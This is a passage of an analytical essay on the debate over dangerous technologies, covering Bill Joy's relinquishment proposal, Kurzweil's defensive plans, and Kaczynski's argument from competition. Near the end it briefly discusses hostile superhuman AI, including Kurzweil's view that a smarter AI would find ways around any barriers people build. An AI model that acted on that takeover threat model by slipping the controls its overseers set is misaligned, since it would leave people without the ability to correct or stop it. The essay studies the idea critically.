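Joy uses the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, to show how well-meaning scientists lose control of their work. Many of them joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. That reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and some physicists suggested stopping. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for going on, so that the new United Nations would know atomic weapons existed. Joy suspects the work really continued because of momentum, since the first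 test was only weeks away. The physicists went ahead with that test even though one of their calculations had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

After the war Oppenheimer helped draft a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version reached the United Nations in June 1946, but the members never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both powers had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. The chance to prevent the arms race had lasted a few years at most.

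Joy's analogy with the atomic bomb supports his warning about dangerous research better than it supports a plan for giving that research up. He points out that nobody now faces an enemy like Hitler, so there is no emergency to excuse haste, but he admits that the problem was simpler in 1945. Governments could separate military from commercial uses of nuclear technology reasonably well, and instruments could detect radioactivity, but neither is true of the work done in gene laboratories or software companies.

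### What Joy would have people give up

Joy considers two alternatives, space colonisation and defensive shields, before he proposes relinquishment. He objects that colonising space would abandon most people, and that the same dangers might follow the colonists. Shields seem to him either impossible to build in the time available or as dangerous as the threats they are meant to stop. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt down runaway replicators. Joy answers that it could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere.

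Joy's remaining option is relinquishment, which would hold back the technologies he considers too dangerous by restricting the search for "certain kinds of knowledge". The proposal is broad because it covers research as well as weapons and products, but he does not list the research he means. He says that people could work out what to relinquish if they first agreed on what they wanted. His approval of the engineered rice shows that he does not want to end all genetic engineering.

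He was somewhat more exact in a later article for The Washington Post. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who quoted it in The New York Review of Books in 2003, Joy listed five first steps:

1. Scientists, engineers and business leaders vow not to work on actual or potential weapons of mass destruction.
2. An international body examines the dangers and ethics of new technology in public.
3. Companies carry stricter liability for the consequences of their products, through insurance.
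4. International authorities control knowledge that has great potential but is too dangerous for the market.
5. Researchers stop pursuing whatever is so dangerous that it would be better if nobody ever had it.

So only the last category is forbidden to everyone. The insurance step is stricter than it sounds, because Joy had cited an argument, in a note to the *Wired* essay, that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere and that strict liability should therefore, in theory, stop nanotechnology altogether.

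Joy wants verification arrangements similar to those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their work to scrutiny, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. He expects strong resistance to the loss of privacy. The biological weapons arrangements are a poor model, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provides for no routine inspections, and Dyson notes that the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale until 1991. Joy mainly admires an earlier decision by the United States to give up its biological weapons unilaterally, on the grounds that it would be safer if such weapons were never developed for others to copy.

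The scientists' pledge would resemble the Hippocratic oath. They would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, including the knowledge-enabled kind, and would report colleagues who did, even at great personal sacrifice. A London group had already drawn up such a pledge for scientists, engineers and executives. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* prints its opening, which begins with a promise to work "with conscience and dignity".

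### Could anyone enforce it?

The fullest argument that relinquishment cannot work came from Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to outgrow their biological limits. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he points out that governments failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He argues that six billion people will not all agree to forgo technologies that promise cures, wealth and military power. Those who agree will be the responsible ones, so a partial ban would disarm them and leave the most dangerous knowledge to everyone else. He wants open societies to speed up instead and build defences.

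Several readers made similar objections in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), a page of letters about the essay. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, thought the world would need a police state to hunt down forbidden research, and that the hunt would work about as well as the drug war. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about how narrowly to define the research to be given up, and that banning broad fields would drive them underground.

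Joy's partial answer is that research builds on other research. A terrorist who must discover everything alone is much less dangerous than one who can copy the results of a thousand well-funded laboratories. Another reader, Trevor Goldstein, saw a paradox in the essay, because Joy says that ideas can't go back in the box and yet wants to limit them. Joy's answer also addresses this, since ideas that can't go back have to be limited before they come out.

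Giving up dangerous research requires someone to recognise dangerous knowledge before anybody has it. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that people can do this. In excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observed that people still can't say whether cars have been good or bad on balance. Joy needs a cruder judgment, since he wants to rule out only what could cause a catastrophe. Even so, research that leads to a treatment and research that leads to a weapon may look alike until a late stage.

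Joy and More disagree mainly about whether defence can keep up with attack, and neither gives much evidence. Joy dismisses defence in a few paragraphs, and his main historical example, President Reagan's proposed missile shield, concerns weapons that don't copy themselves. More lists some safeguards against accidents, such as nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient, but he more or less concedes that a hostile designer would leave such safeguards out.

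### Is the forecast sound?

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid accuse Joy of tunnel vision because he follows the technology and leaves out the society around it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. They argue that protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours prevented both outcomes by slowing the technology to a crawl. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable a year before Brown and Duguid wrote, but then consumers boycotted the food and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

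Brown and Duguid say futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that once somebody has taken the first step, all the others look trivial. They say Joy skips the steps between genetic engineering and a plague, and between computer simulations of nanomachines and nanomachines out of control. They had worked with Drexler at Xerox and thought his devices possible in theory, but nobody had described in detail how to build them.

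Joy could reply that Brown and Duguid's examples all concern large, visible industries. A power company needs a site and a seed company needs customers, so neighbours and shoppers have some influence over them, but not over an angry biologist with a private laboratory. The social forces that Brown and Duguid describe are therefore a better answer to Joy's fears about robots, which companies would build and sell, than to his fear of a plague. Brown and Duguid also grant that warnings can help. They think Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun food, helped to prevent famine by alarming people into action. Joy could accept this point, since he wrote to prompt such action himself.

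Their charge that Joy skipped steps weakens his case more, particularly his dates. Joy infers from faster computers that an intelligent robot may be possible by 2030, and says almost nothing about the software it would need. Jim Davies, a graduate student in robotics, wrote to Wired that much advanced research did not even use the full power of existing computers, because a poor understanding of intelligence held it back. Another reader, Jennifer Pournelle, thought that people who could not write a word processor without bugs were a very long way from Joy's apocalypse. Joy had drawn the opposite lesson from a career spent struggling to make software reliable. He expected people to build powerful machines anyway, and to build them badly. Unreliable software may well delay the danger, but it is no reason to expect a safe result.

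### Would it be right?

More also attacks Joy's values. He compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief demands little and might bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment would be the obvious choice if it too demanded little and greatly reduced the risk of extinction, but More denies both. He thinks it has practically no chance of succeeding worldwide, and that people would die of diseases the forbidden technologies could have cured. He regards ageing as already a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time.

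This estimate of the harm assumes that Joy would halt whole fields, which the essay never proposes. More also wrongly claims that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines. But More goes on to argue that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he values the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above mere survival. Evidence about risk could not settle that disagreement. Joy regards near immortality as only one possible utopia, and prefers another, fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. Joy could add that extinction would also end the search for knowledge, and that More is accepting the risk on behalf of billions of people who have not agreed to it. More could reply that Joy would be giving up cures on behalf of people who have not agreed to that either.

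Dyson defends free inquiry without dismissing the danger. Joy had quoted him as evidence against the atomic scientists, citing his remark about the "technical arrogance" that overcomes people when they see what their minds can do. The two men debated at Davos in January 2001, where the organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian position, so his case may overstate his own view. In The New York Review of Books he agrees that the dangers are real, and elsewhere he says they come from biology, not nanotechnology. But he calls Joy's remedy censorship, and says that Joy ignores how well biologists had regulated their own riskiest experiments since the 1970s. He appeals to John Milton, who told the English Parliament in 1644 that it should punish books only after they had done harm and never ban them in advance. Dyson points out that Parliament also had reason to fear deaths and irreversible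 damage, since religious books had helped to start wars.

Milton's rule works only if enough people survive the harm to punish those responsible and learn from it. England survived its civil war, but an engineered plague or a runaway replicator, which is the case Joy has in mind, might leave no survivors. The parallel with books therefore fits lesser accidents better than the worst ones.

Joy came to doubt his remedy. In the Wired interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said that he had written two books to follow the essay but was holding them back. He said the first was a wake-up call that people no longer needed, and the second offered prescriptions that did not satisfy him. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* quotes him from the same interview as saying that people should do whatever they can "to give the good guys a head start", which is closer to More's position than to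 relinquishment. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, summarizes Joy's message by then as limiting access to information and technologies that could give malicious individuals unprecedented power. Under that approach, researchers could continue much of the work as long as somebody controlled who saw the results.

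## Ray Kurzweil's plan for managing the risks

Kurzweil shares most of Joy's fears. In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to the *Wired* essay, Kurzweil (2000) says that he often ends up defending Joy at public debates against people who doubt that self-replicating technologies are feasible. He expected that ordinary biotechnology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he objects to Joy's remedy, which he takes to be halting research in whole fields such as nanotechnology.

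Joy later told Kurzweil that he had never meant to propose broad relinquishment. By 2005 Joy was a venture capitalist who invested in nanotechnology for renewable energy, and he wanted to forbid only the most dangerous kinds, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Others still defended broad relinquishment, including McKibben, who thinks the world may already have enough technology.

### The case against broad relinquishment

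Kurzweil's main practical objection is that nanotechnology is not a separate field that anyone could close down. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that engineers were advancing it on hundreds of fronts, through small steps that were each harmless. By his estimate, they were making the parts of machines and circuits 5.6 times smaller in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s whether or not anybody set out to build it. (By 2005 he had cut the estimate to about four.)

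Companies take these steps because they are profitable. One of Kurzweil's firms sold speech-recognition software, and sales rose whenever the firm made the program slightly more intelligent. The previous version would fetch perhaps a quarter of the price of the current one, and the firm could not give away the version before that. A few competitors that fell behind went out of business. Kurzweil says people would have to repeal capitalism to stop companies from taking these steps.

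Kurzweil concludes that giving up nanotechnology would require giving up nearly all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce. He supports this with a passage by Kaczynski. He names Kaczynski only after the quotation, as he did in the book that startled Joy. Kaczynski argues that society can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because medicine, for example, depends on a rich economy and on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Kurzweil agrees that the benefits and dangers are entangled but, unlike Kaczynski, thinks the benefits are greater.

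Kurzweil also argues, much as More did, that a ban would drive the work underground and deprive responsible researchers of the tools they might use to build defences. He asks whether anyone would tell cancer patients that society was cancelling work on their treatments because somebody might misuse the methods. He claims that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease leads to a million American deaths. About that many Americans died of heart and circulatory disease each year at the time, so he is assuming a treatment that saves everyone.

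### Testing the claim of inevitability

All of these objections except the one about lives lost depend on the assumption that the technologies will arrive whatever anyone decides. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes Kurzweil as saying that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "cannot be stopped", and that "This is a race, and there is no alternative."

The trend towards smaller parts is weak support for such a strong claim. It may well make chips with features a few nanometres wide unavoidable, but such chips can't copy themselves in the wild. Somebody would have to design a free-living replicator on purpose, and a rule could forbid that last step even if every earlier step was harmless and profitable. Kurzweil seems to agree, since he wants engineers to give up building such replicators.

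Some of Kurzweil's own complaints also weaken his argument. He says that American regulators delay new medical technologies by five to ten years, that a single death in a gene-therapy trial can severely restrict research, and that activists held back the vitamin A rice that Joy approved of by at least five years. All of this happened without a totalitarian state. Kurzweil could answer that delay isn't prevention, and he expects useful technologies to win in the end. But if attack and defence are in a race, as he says, a five-year delay on one side could decide it.

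Kurzweil's argument about underground work fits badly with his law of accelerating returns, which relies on investment and on shared earlier inventions. A forbidden field would lose most of its investors and all of its journals, so it should slow a great deal, much as Joy argued about the lone terrorist. A ban would also slow the defenders, perhaps more, because they would obey it. Which effect is larger probably varies by field, and Kurzweil gives no estimate for any field.

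At the 2003 hearing, experts told the committee that nobody could stall the march of nanotechnology, and pointed to their peers around the world, according to a newspaper story that Winner (2003) reproduced. Winner was by his own account the only witness to question the basic case for supporting nanotechnology over other national needs. He suggested that panels of citizens should help to assess it. Technopolis' *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003), a post on his weblog, reports that the House wrote a version of the idea into its bill within a month. Legislators could therefore at least influence who had a say, but because the bill promoted nanotechnology, the episode can't show whether they could have stopped it.

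Kurzweil's alternative also needs a good deal of policing. He wants law-enforcement agencies to use computer-assisted surveillance, and he expects that once software runs inside people's bodies and brains, governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He acknowledges that they could abuse this power. A worldwide ban would presumably be more intrusive than his plan, but the difference is smaller than he suggests.

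A narrower claim survives, that no government can stop a broad and useful field everywhere and for good. That is plausible, and it is enough to rule out the most sweeping proposals. It doesn't follow that nobody can prevent particular devices or withhold particular facts, and Kurzweil's plan depends on people being able to do both. (Kaczynski is more pessimistic, because he thinks competition defeats any attempt to steer technology.)

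### The 1918 influenza genome

Kurzweil's version of relinquishment, which he calls fine-grained, means giving up specific dangerous applications while the wider field continues. The clearest example dates from October 2005. American government and university scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US health department had published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, a New York Times article, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome extremely foolish.

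In the excerpt printed by Boing Boing (2005), they describe the genome as "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction" and say that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb. They consider publishing the genome even more dangerous, partly because, as Joy had argued earlier, such a weapon needs no rare materials. They think the virus would be difficult to make, but far from impossible. They also expect it could kill more people, since a bomb in a modern city might kill a million, whereas a contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions or more.

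Kurzweil and Joy wanted scientists to publish particular findings, such as a mutation that may partly explain why the influenza virus was so deadly, but to share its complete sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. The journal *Science* had made public release of the sequence a condition of publishing the paper. Kurzweil and Joy asked scientific organisations for international agreements to limit such publications. They also wanted "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses, as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*.

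"Relinquishment" is a rather strong word for this, since the research would continue and only access to its results would change. Supporters of publication argued that the data would help scientists across the world detect and resist future pandemics. This argument is especially strong against Kurzweil, because he credits the success of defences against computer viruses to the wide availability of the necessary knowledge. He could reply that responsible researchers would still have the data. But someone would have to decide who is responsible, and might exclude a young scientist facing an outbreak in a poor country.

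Such a measure can easily come too late. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* quotes him urging immediate steps to remove the sequence from the web, but he and Joy admit in their article that this is a bit like getting horses back into the barn. Secrecy works only if it starts before the first release and nearly everyone who holds the information cooperates. In his essay for the Extropy Institute, Max More expected fine-grained relinquishment to reduce the danger "among those willing to play this game", a group that excludes the people Joy feared most.

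### Defences against engineered disease

Kurzweil considers biology the most immediate danger, because he expects self-replicating nanotechnology and superhuman machines to come later. His most urgent recommendation is to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defence. He would spend most of it at first on medicines that work against many viruses, because nobody will have time to develop a separate remedy for each new threat. His favourite candidate in 2005 was RNA interference, a way of blocking the activity of chosen genes, including those a virus needs to multiply. Existing vaccines may not be enough. In 2001, researchers in Australia working with mousepox, a disease of mice, accidentally produced a virus that the vaccine could not stop.

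The plan also relies on speed. A worldwide programme would test random blood samples for unknown pathogens, and laboratories would sequence any it found. In 2003 researchers sequenced the SARS virus within 31 days of the outbreak, which soon led to a test, although Kurzweil grants that old methods such as quarantine and face masks also helped contain the disease. He contrasts this with HIV, which he wrongly says took fifteen years to sequence. Researchers published HIV's full sequence in early 1985, less than two years after the first report of the virus. Sequencing did become much faster, but by less than he says.

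Under Kurzweil's plan, biologists would follow professional guidelines like those they drew up at Asilomar in California in 1975 for gene-splicing experiments, and he accepts that brief, well-defined moratoriums may sometimes be necessary. He also wants lighter regulation, because people developing an antidote need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, while a terrorist does not. Where nobody could ethically expose volunteers to a pathogen, he would accept animal tests and simulations in place of human trials, and he wants the public to tolerate more risk from new treatments. The approval rules do put defenders at a disadvantage, but regulators insist on trials partly because a vaccine goes into millions of healthy people, and if a hasty one harmed some of them, others might refuse the next.

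### The precedent of computer viruses

Kurzweil's main evidence that defence can keep up is the response to computer viruses, which replicate but aren't alive. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers built what he calls an immune system without an overall plan, by responding to each new attack and gradually learning to detect infections early. In 2000 he estimated, without giving a source, that the damage was much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He points out that this happened in an industry with almost no regulation.

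The parallel holds in some respects. Biologists, like programmers, can read the attacker's code, send it to colleagues in minutes and look for the same pattern elsewhere. They are also likely to outnumber the attackers and have far more money.

The comparison with software holds less well for how quickly a threat can be fixed. A software company can write a fix and send it to millions of machines within days, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but the first vaccines to pass large trials reached the public only that December, when more than a million people had already died. Kurzweil blames mostly regulation for how slowly medicine moves. But programmers can risk a bad fix because they can wipe a machine and start again, and doctors can't do that with a patient, so lighter regulation would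 shorten the delay but not remove it.

Bodies also can't receive software updates as computers do. Kurzweil expects this to change once people have nanobots in their blood, but he acknowledges that their bodies would then be vulnerable to hostile software too. Computers that run the same program share its weaknesses, whereas people's immune systems differ, which gives them some protection. Kurzweil notes that even the bubonic plague did not kill everyone in Europe, but he fears that genetic engineers could overcome this protection.

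The analogy is weakest where a single release could be fatal. Kurzweil's damage figure is a total for many attacks, nearly all of them survivable. If a defence stops 99.9 percent of attacks and people make a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. A successful attack on computers might cause a week of costly disruption, but a sufficiently deadly pathogen could end civilization. Kurzweil himself says that nobody can rely on trial and error against dangers of this kind, yet programmers used trial and error to build the defences he offers as a model.

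Kurzweil replies to the concern about deadliness that many people are willing to release computer viruses, and society responds in a fairly relaxed way, because the viruses rarely kill. He argues that fewer people would create a deadly replicator and that society would respond much more strongly to one. Deadliness probably would deter pranksters and thieves, but that is little comfort about the few people who want to kill on a large scale. A strong response also helps only if there is time for one.

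### Rules and police for nanotechnology

Kurzweil estimated how fast grey goo could spread. He assumed 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms in all living things and a million in each nanobot, so nanobots would have to make 10³⁹ copies to consume everything. That takes about 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, the minimum estimated by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, this would take about three and a half hours. A thousandfold error in either starting figure would change the time by only ten doublings, or about 17 minutes.

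In practice such tiny machines would move slowly. Kurzweil thinks they would need weeks to spread around the world, so people would see them coming. He worries more about an attack in two stages. The nanobots would first spread thinly everywhere, using one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, and then multiply in place. The second stage would need only about 50 doublings, which would take less than 90 minutes.

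To prevent accidents, he endorses guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. As Kurzweil presented them to Congress, the main ones are:

- No artificial replicator may be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Designers should avoid self-replicating manufacturing systems that can evolve.
- Designs should limit how far devices can multiply and make any replicating system traceable.
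- Where possible, only responsible people who have accepted the guidelines should get the means of molecular manufacturing, though anyone may have the finished products.

The institute also suggested that replication should require some material that nature doesn't supply, that manufacturing devices should be unable to copy themselves, and that the codes for replication should be encrypted and expire after a time.

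The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed a way to control those codes, which he calls the broadcast architecture. A device would have to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so switching off the server would stop replication. A living cell carries its own instructions. Kurzweil (2006) argues in a lecture that this difference will make nanotechnology inherently safer than biology, though he had told Congress that nanobots could be physically stronger and more intelligent than living things.

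He doesn't claim that such rules would stop a deliberate attack. A hostile designer could give each device enough memory to keep the codes and pass them on, and people have easily defeated the copy protection on music files.

He therefore also wants a planetary immune system of defensive nanobots, like the one Drexler proposed. For this he makes an exception to the guideline against replication in nature. Freitas thinks it would be enough to have factories ready to turn out defenders that can't copy themselves. Kurzweil agrees for the early years, but expects that the defenders will eventually have to replicate on the spot to keep pace with the attackers. (His other exception is for probes that explore other planetary systems.)

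Joy objects that such a system might attack the biosphere. Kurzweil replies that the human immune system can also attack the body it protects, yet people would hardly last more than a few weeks without one. He adds that defences will develop anyway, one response at a time, as they did against computer viruses.

This is a good reply if rogue nanobots already exist. It is a weaker reason for letting that happen, since a world without free-living replicators would need no defence against them. The comparison also leaves out that immune systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years. When one failed, other animals survived, but the planet would have only one immune system.

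In the same lecture, Kurzweil (2006) raises the further difficulty that defensive nanobots spread through the biosphere sound just like the first stage of the stealthy attack. They would differ only in their software, which a hacker might change. He accepts this elsewhere and concludes that software security will be critical to human survival.

### Artificial intelligence

Kurzweil's plan relies on each new technology to deal with the dangers of the one before it. He expected nanobots to end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, though nobody had built them by late 2026. He expected artificial intelligence at or above the human level to end the threat from hostile nanobots. This leaves open what would guard against a hostile artificial intelligence.

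Kurzweil admits that he has no sure way to control an AI more intelligent than people. The broadcast architecture would work only because nanobots are not intelligent, and he thinks that a greater intelligence will always find a way around barriers built by a lesser one. Yudkowsky had studied how to design "friendly AI", which would stay friendly to people as it rewrote itself, and had warned that the first design must contain no error that people can't recover from. Kurzweil finds such proposals useful for discussion but doesn't believe that anyone can yet guarantee they would work.

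Kurzweil relies on good values and on merging humans with machines. He wants people to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity now, in the hope that machines will reflect them. He thinks an open market would help, because customers have to accept each small step. He also expects artificial intelligence to develop inside people's bodies and brains, and so share human values as part of humanity. He concedes that the advice about values is vague and that the strategy isn't foolproof.

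The market seems a poor safeguard, because customers choose what suits them and may buy something that endangers everybody else. It is also unclear which values the machines would adopt. Kurzweil himself told Congress that there appeared to be a "lack of consensus on what those values should be". Merging with machines would not make anyone kinder either, and a malicious person with a greatly expanded mind would be more dangerous.

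Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, calls the book good but complains that it treats the threat from artificial intelligence far less adequately than those from genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Hibbard rejects the idea that no technical strategy can work, and he wants governments to regulate artificial intelligence. Kurzweil argues that secretive government programmes, and the underground work that would accompany them, would make the situation less stable. This hardly answers Hibbard's call for regulation, since regulators can work in public.

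Kurzweil has stayed optimistic. According to the publisher's description of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he argues that people "can and will transform life on Earth profoundly for the better". But his plan has a gap. He expects machines to reach the human level by 2029 and people to merge with them only by 2045, so merging could protect hardly anyone for as long as sixteen years.

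## Theodore Kaczynski's argument from competition

Theodore Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. His writing belongs in this debate only because Joy, Kurzweil and several philosophers have answered it, and readers need to know the argument to judge their answers. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen, one of his harshest critics, argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) for discussing such ideas openly, because they are already widely known and because pointing out the errors may dissuade people drawn to them.

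David Skrbina, a philosopher who corresponded with Kaczynski for years, is much more sympathetic, though he doesn't endorse the calls for violence. According to a university outline of his introduction to Kaczynski's essays, *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery (2010)*, he warns against the ad hominem fallacy of attacking the person instead of the argument. He is right about the logic, since Kaczynski's murders don't make his premises false.

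Kurzweil hopes that people will survive the arrival of superior machines by merging with them. Kaczynski replies that nobody would have a reason to keep the merged people alive.

### What the manifesto claims

In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), which he signed "FC", Kaczynski says that people have a need, probably biological, for what he calls the "power process". They need goals that take effort, and they need to reach some of them. Most also need autonomy, though he allows that some may not. On his account, people who had to feed and defend themselves met this need every day. Industrial society supplies food and shelter for little effort, but leaves people helpless against threats such as nuclear accidents and economic slumps. People therefore take up "surrogate activities", his term for pursuing goals they invent for the sake of fulfilment. He counts most scientific research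 among these activities and thinks they never fully satisfy anyone.

Kaczynski also argued that people could drift into depending on machines, and this passage alarmed Joy. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, summarises his other scenarios. A small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else. It might then kill off the surplus population or, if soft-hearted, keep people fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, like "domestic animals". If machines took over only the simpler work, people would have to keep retraining to compete for the remaining jobs.

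The newsletter objects that more people had jobs in 2023 than ever before. This is evidence against the trend Kaczynski thought had already begun, but much weaker evidence against the scenarios, most of which assume far better machines than existed in 2023.

Moen mainly objects that the manifesto relies on value judgments that Kaczynski never states or defends. Kaczynski concedes that disease threatened "primitive man", but says that he could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why an office worker can't be stoic too. He concludes that Kaczynski gives great weight to harms from technology and hardly any to harms from nature. By these standards, Moen says, industrial society cannot be judged favourably. Even the freedom to leave for the woods, which Kaczynski himself used, doesn't count in its favour, because society grants that freedom and so keeps people "on a leash".

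This objection weakens the manifesto much more than it weakens Kaczynski's later argument against Kurzweil. There he grants, for the sake of argument, that people want very long lives, but predicts that they won't get them. A person can be grateful for antibiotics and still question who will pay for them when no employer or army needs the patient.

### Self-propagating systems

The prediction depends on a theory of competition. Kaczynski (2011), in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, defines a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation. It may propagate by growing or by giving rise to new systems with some of its traits. His examples include wolf packs, beehives, nations, companies, trade unions and political parties. Kaczynski says that such a system "pursues" an advantage whenever its behaviour has the same effect as deliberate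 pursuit would, even if the system has no intentions.

Supporters of technology can accept this description too. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom Kaczynski attacks along with Kurzweil, agrees in The Technium that the technological system as a whole "seeks and grabs resources for its own expansion", but he thinks this expansion is good.

Kaczynski's basic principle is that the systems best suited to surviving and spreading tend to survive and spread. He admits that this is a tautology. The theory's content comes from his claim that competition rewards short-term success. He imagines several small kingdoms in a forest. The kingdom that clears the most trees can feed the most people and raise the largest army, so it conquers any kingdom that spares its trees. Eventually reckless kingdoms hold the whole region, the forest is gone, and they all collapse. He suspects that something similar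 happens in finance, where a cautious bank loses its depositors to a rash one several years before the rash one fails.

Fast transport and communication now let some of these systems operate worldwide. Kaczynski expects a few of them to gather most of the power and fight over it with modern technology, until they make the planet uninhabitable for complex life. He calls global disaster "a near certainty".

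Kaczynski's evidence can't support his near certainty. He says he can't prove his seven propositions, but that they are intuitively plausible and seem to fit the behaviour of organisms and organisations. If seven independent propositions were each 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them were true would be about 48 percent. His propositions overlap, so the figure would be higher, but he would still need much more evidence to be nearly certain.

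### The argument against Kurzweil

Kaczynski (2016), in *The techies' wet-dreams*, a part of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, turns this theory against people who expect to live for centuries. He assumes for the sake of argument that the worldwide technological system survives and that engineers learn to preserve bodies indefinitely, merge people with machines and upload minds into computers. (He seriously doubts the last.) His argument then goes as follows:

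1. Self-propagating systems act mainly for their own survival and spread, so they don't do something merely because it is possible and would be good for people.
2. They look after people only while people are useful, and more useful for their cost than any substitute.
3. Machines will make better decisions about the technical matters on which success in competition depends, so people will become superfluous.
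4. Hybrids and uploaded minds will have to shed their human parts to keep up.
5. Competition eventually eliminates nearly all competitors, and it does so sooner when change is faster.
6. So almost nobody will live for centuries, and Kurzweil's own acceleration makes such a life even less likely.

To support the first premise, Kaczynski points out that it is already technically possible to feed, house and protect everyone, yet billions of people still lack food, housing, protection or decent medical care. This is a good objection to Kurzweil, whose evidence is mostly about what engineers will be able to do. Kaczynski grants that evidence supports some of the technical forecasts, including ever faster computers, but says that nothing comparable supports the forecasts of what society will do with the technology.

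Kurzweil could reply that falling prices let individuals decide for themselves. If a treatment costs no more than a telephone, a woman can buy it even if no government or company wants her alive. But she would still need money, and she may have none once her work is worth nothing.

### Selection among a handful of states

Natural selection works best when there are many competitors that copy their traits faithfully and die often. Companies fit this description fairly well. Kurzweil's own story about speech-recognition software, in which the firms that fell behind went out of business, would support Kaczynski's argument. But companies compete under laws, and a law can make a reckless strategy fail.

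States have no such authority above them, which is why Kaczynski's theory depends on them most, but they fit the biological model badly. There are only about two hundred states, of which perhaps ten are great powers, and conquest has eliminated very few since 1945.

Chance matters much more in small groups. In a standard model of selection, one member at a time copies itself, and the copy replaces another member at random. If one member of a group of 1,000 starts with a trait that makes it 5 percent more likely than any other to copy itself, the trait eventually takes over about 4.8 percent of the time, 48 times as often as a trait with no effect. In a group of eight, it takes over about 14.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a trait with no effect. So with only eight great powers, a small advantage from ruthlessness would hardly affect who survived.

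Kaczynski could answer that states don't have to die, because a frightened government copies whatever makes its rivals strong. This seems right, and copying is faster than conquest. However, copying differs from blind selection because people can look ahead and choose what to copy. Governments also copy things other than weapons, and many adopted old-age pensions after Germany introduced them in 1889. Kaczynski would probably say that the pensions strengthened the German state, and Bismarck did hope that they would weaken the socialists. In a note, Kaczynski writes that many apparently kind acts benefit the system that performs them and that the exceptions are relatively insignificant. He could seemingly put any kind act into one of these two groups, so the premise is very difficult to test.

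Even the forest kingdoms are a mixed example. Kaczynski thinks something like this probably happened to the ancient Maya, and cites Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*. The same book describes Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted logging and let the forests recover. The shoguns had subdued their rivals at home and faced little threat from abroad, so they could spare trees without losing a war, which is consistent with Kaczynski's rule.

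Japan's long peace fits Kaczynski's argument less well. He argues that peace would be unstable even if one power ruled the world or a few made a binding agreement. The world would still be so complex and tightly connected that a local failure could spread everywhere. Factions would start fighting once no outside enemy united them, and new challengers would evolve that could escape notice or suppression. Yet Japan's peace lasted more than two centuries and ended only after foreign warships had arrived. Japan is only one country and its peace did end, so the example doesn't refute him. But he gives no timescale, and a forecast of disaster "sooner or later" can't be shown to be wrong.

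Moen also finds a tension between Kaczynski's claim that no society can predict its own behaviour for long and the manifesto's claim that industrial society can end in only two ways, with people either dying out or living as contented domestic animals. Moen says Kaczynski gives no arguments for the second claim. Kaczynski could reply that a casino can predict that a gambler will go broke without predicting any single hand, but the casino can do this because it knows the odds, which nobody knows for civilizations.

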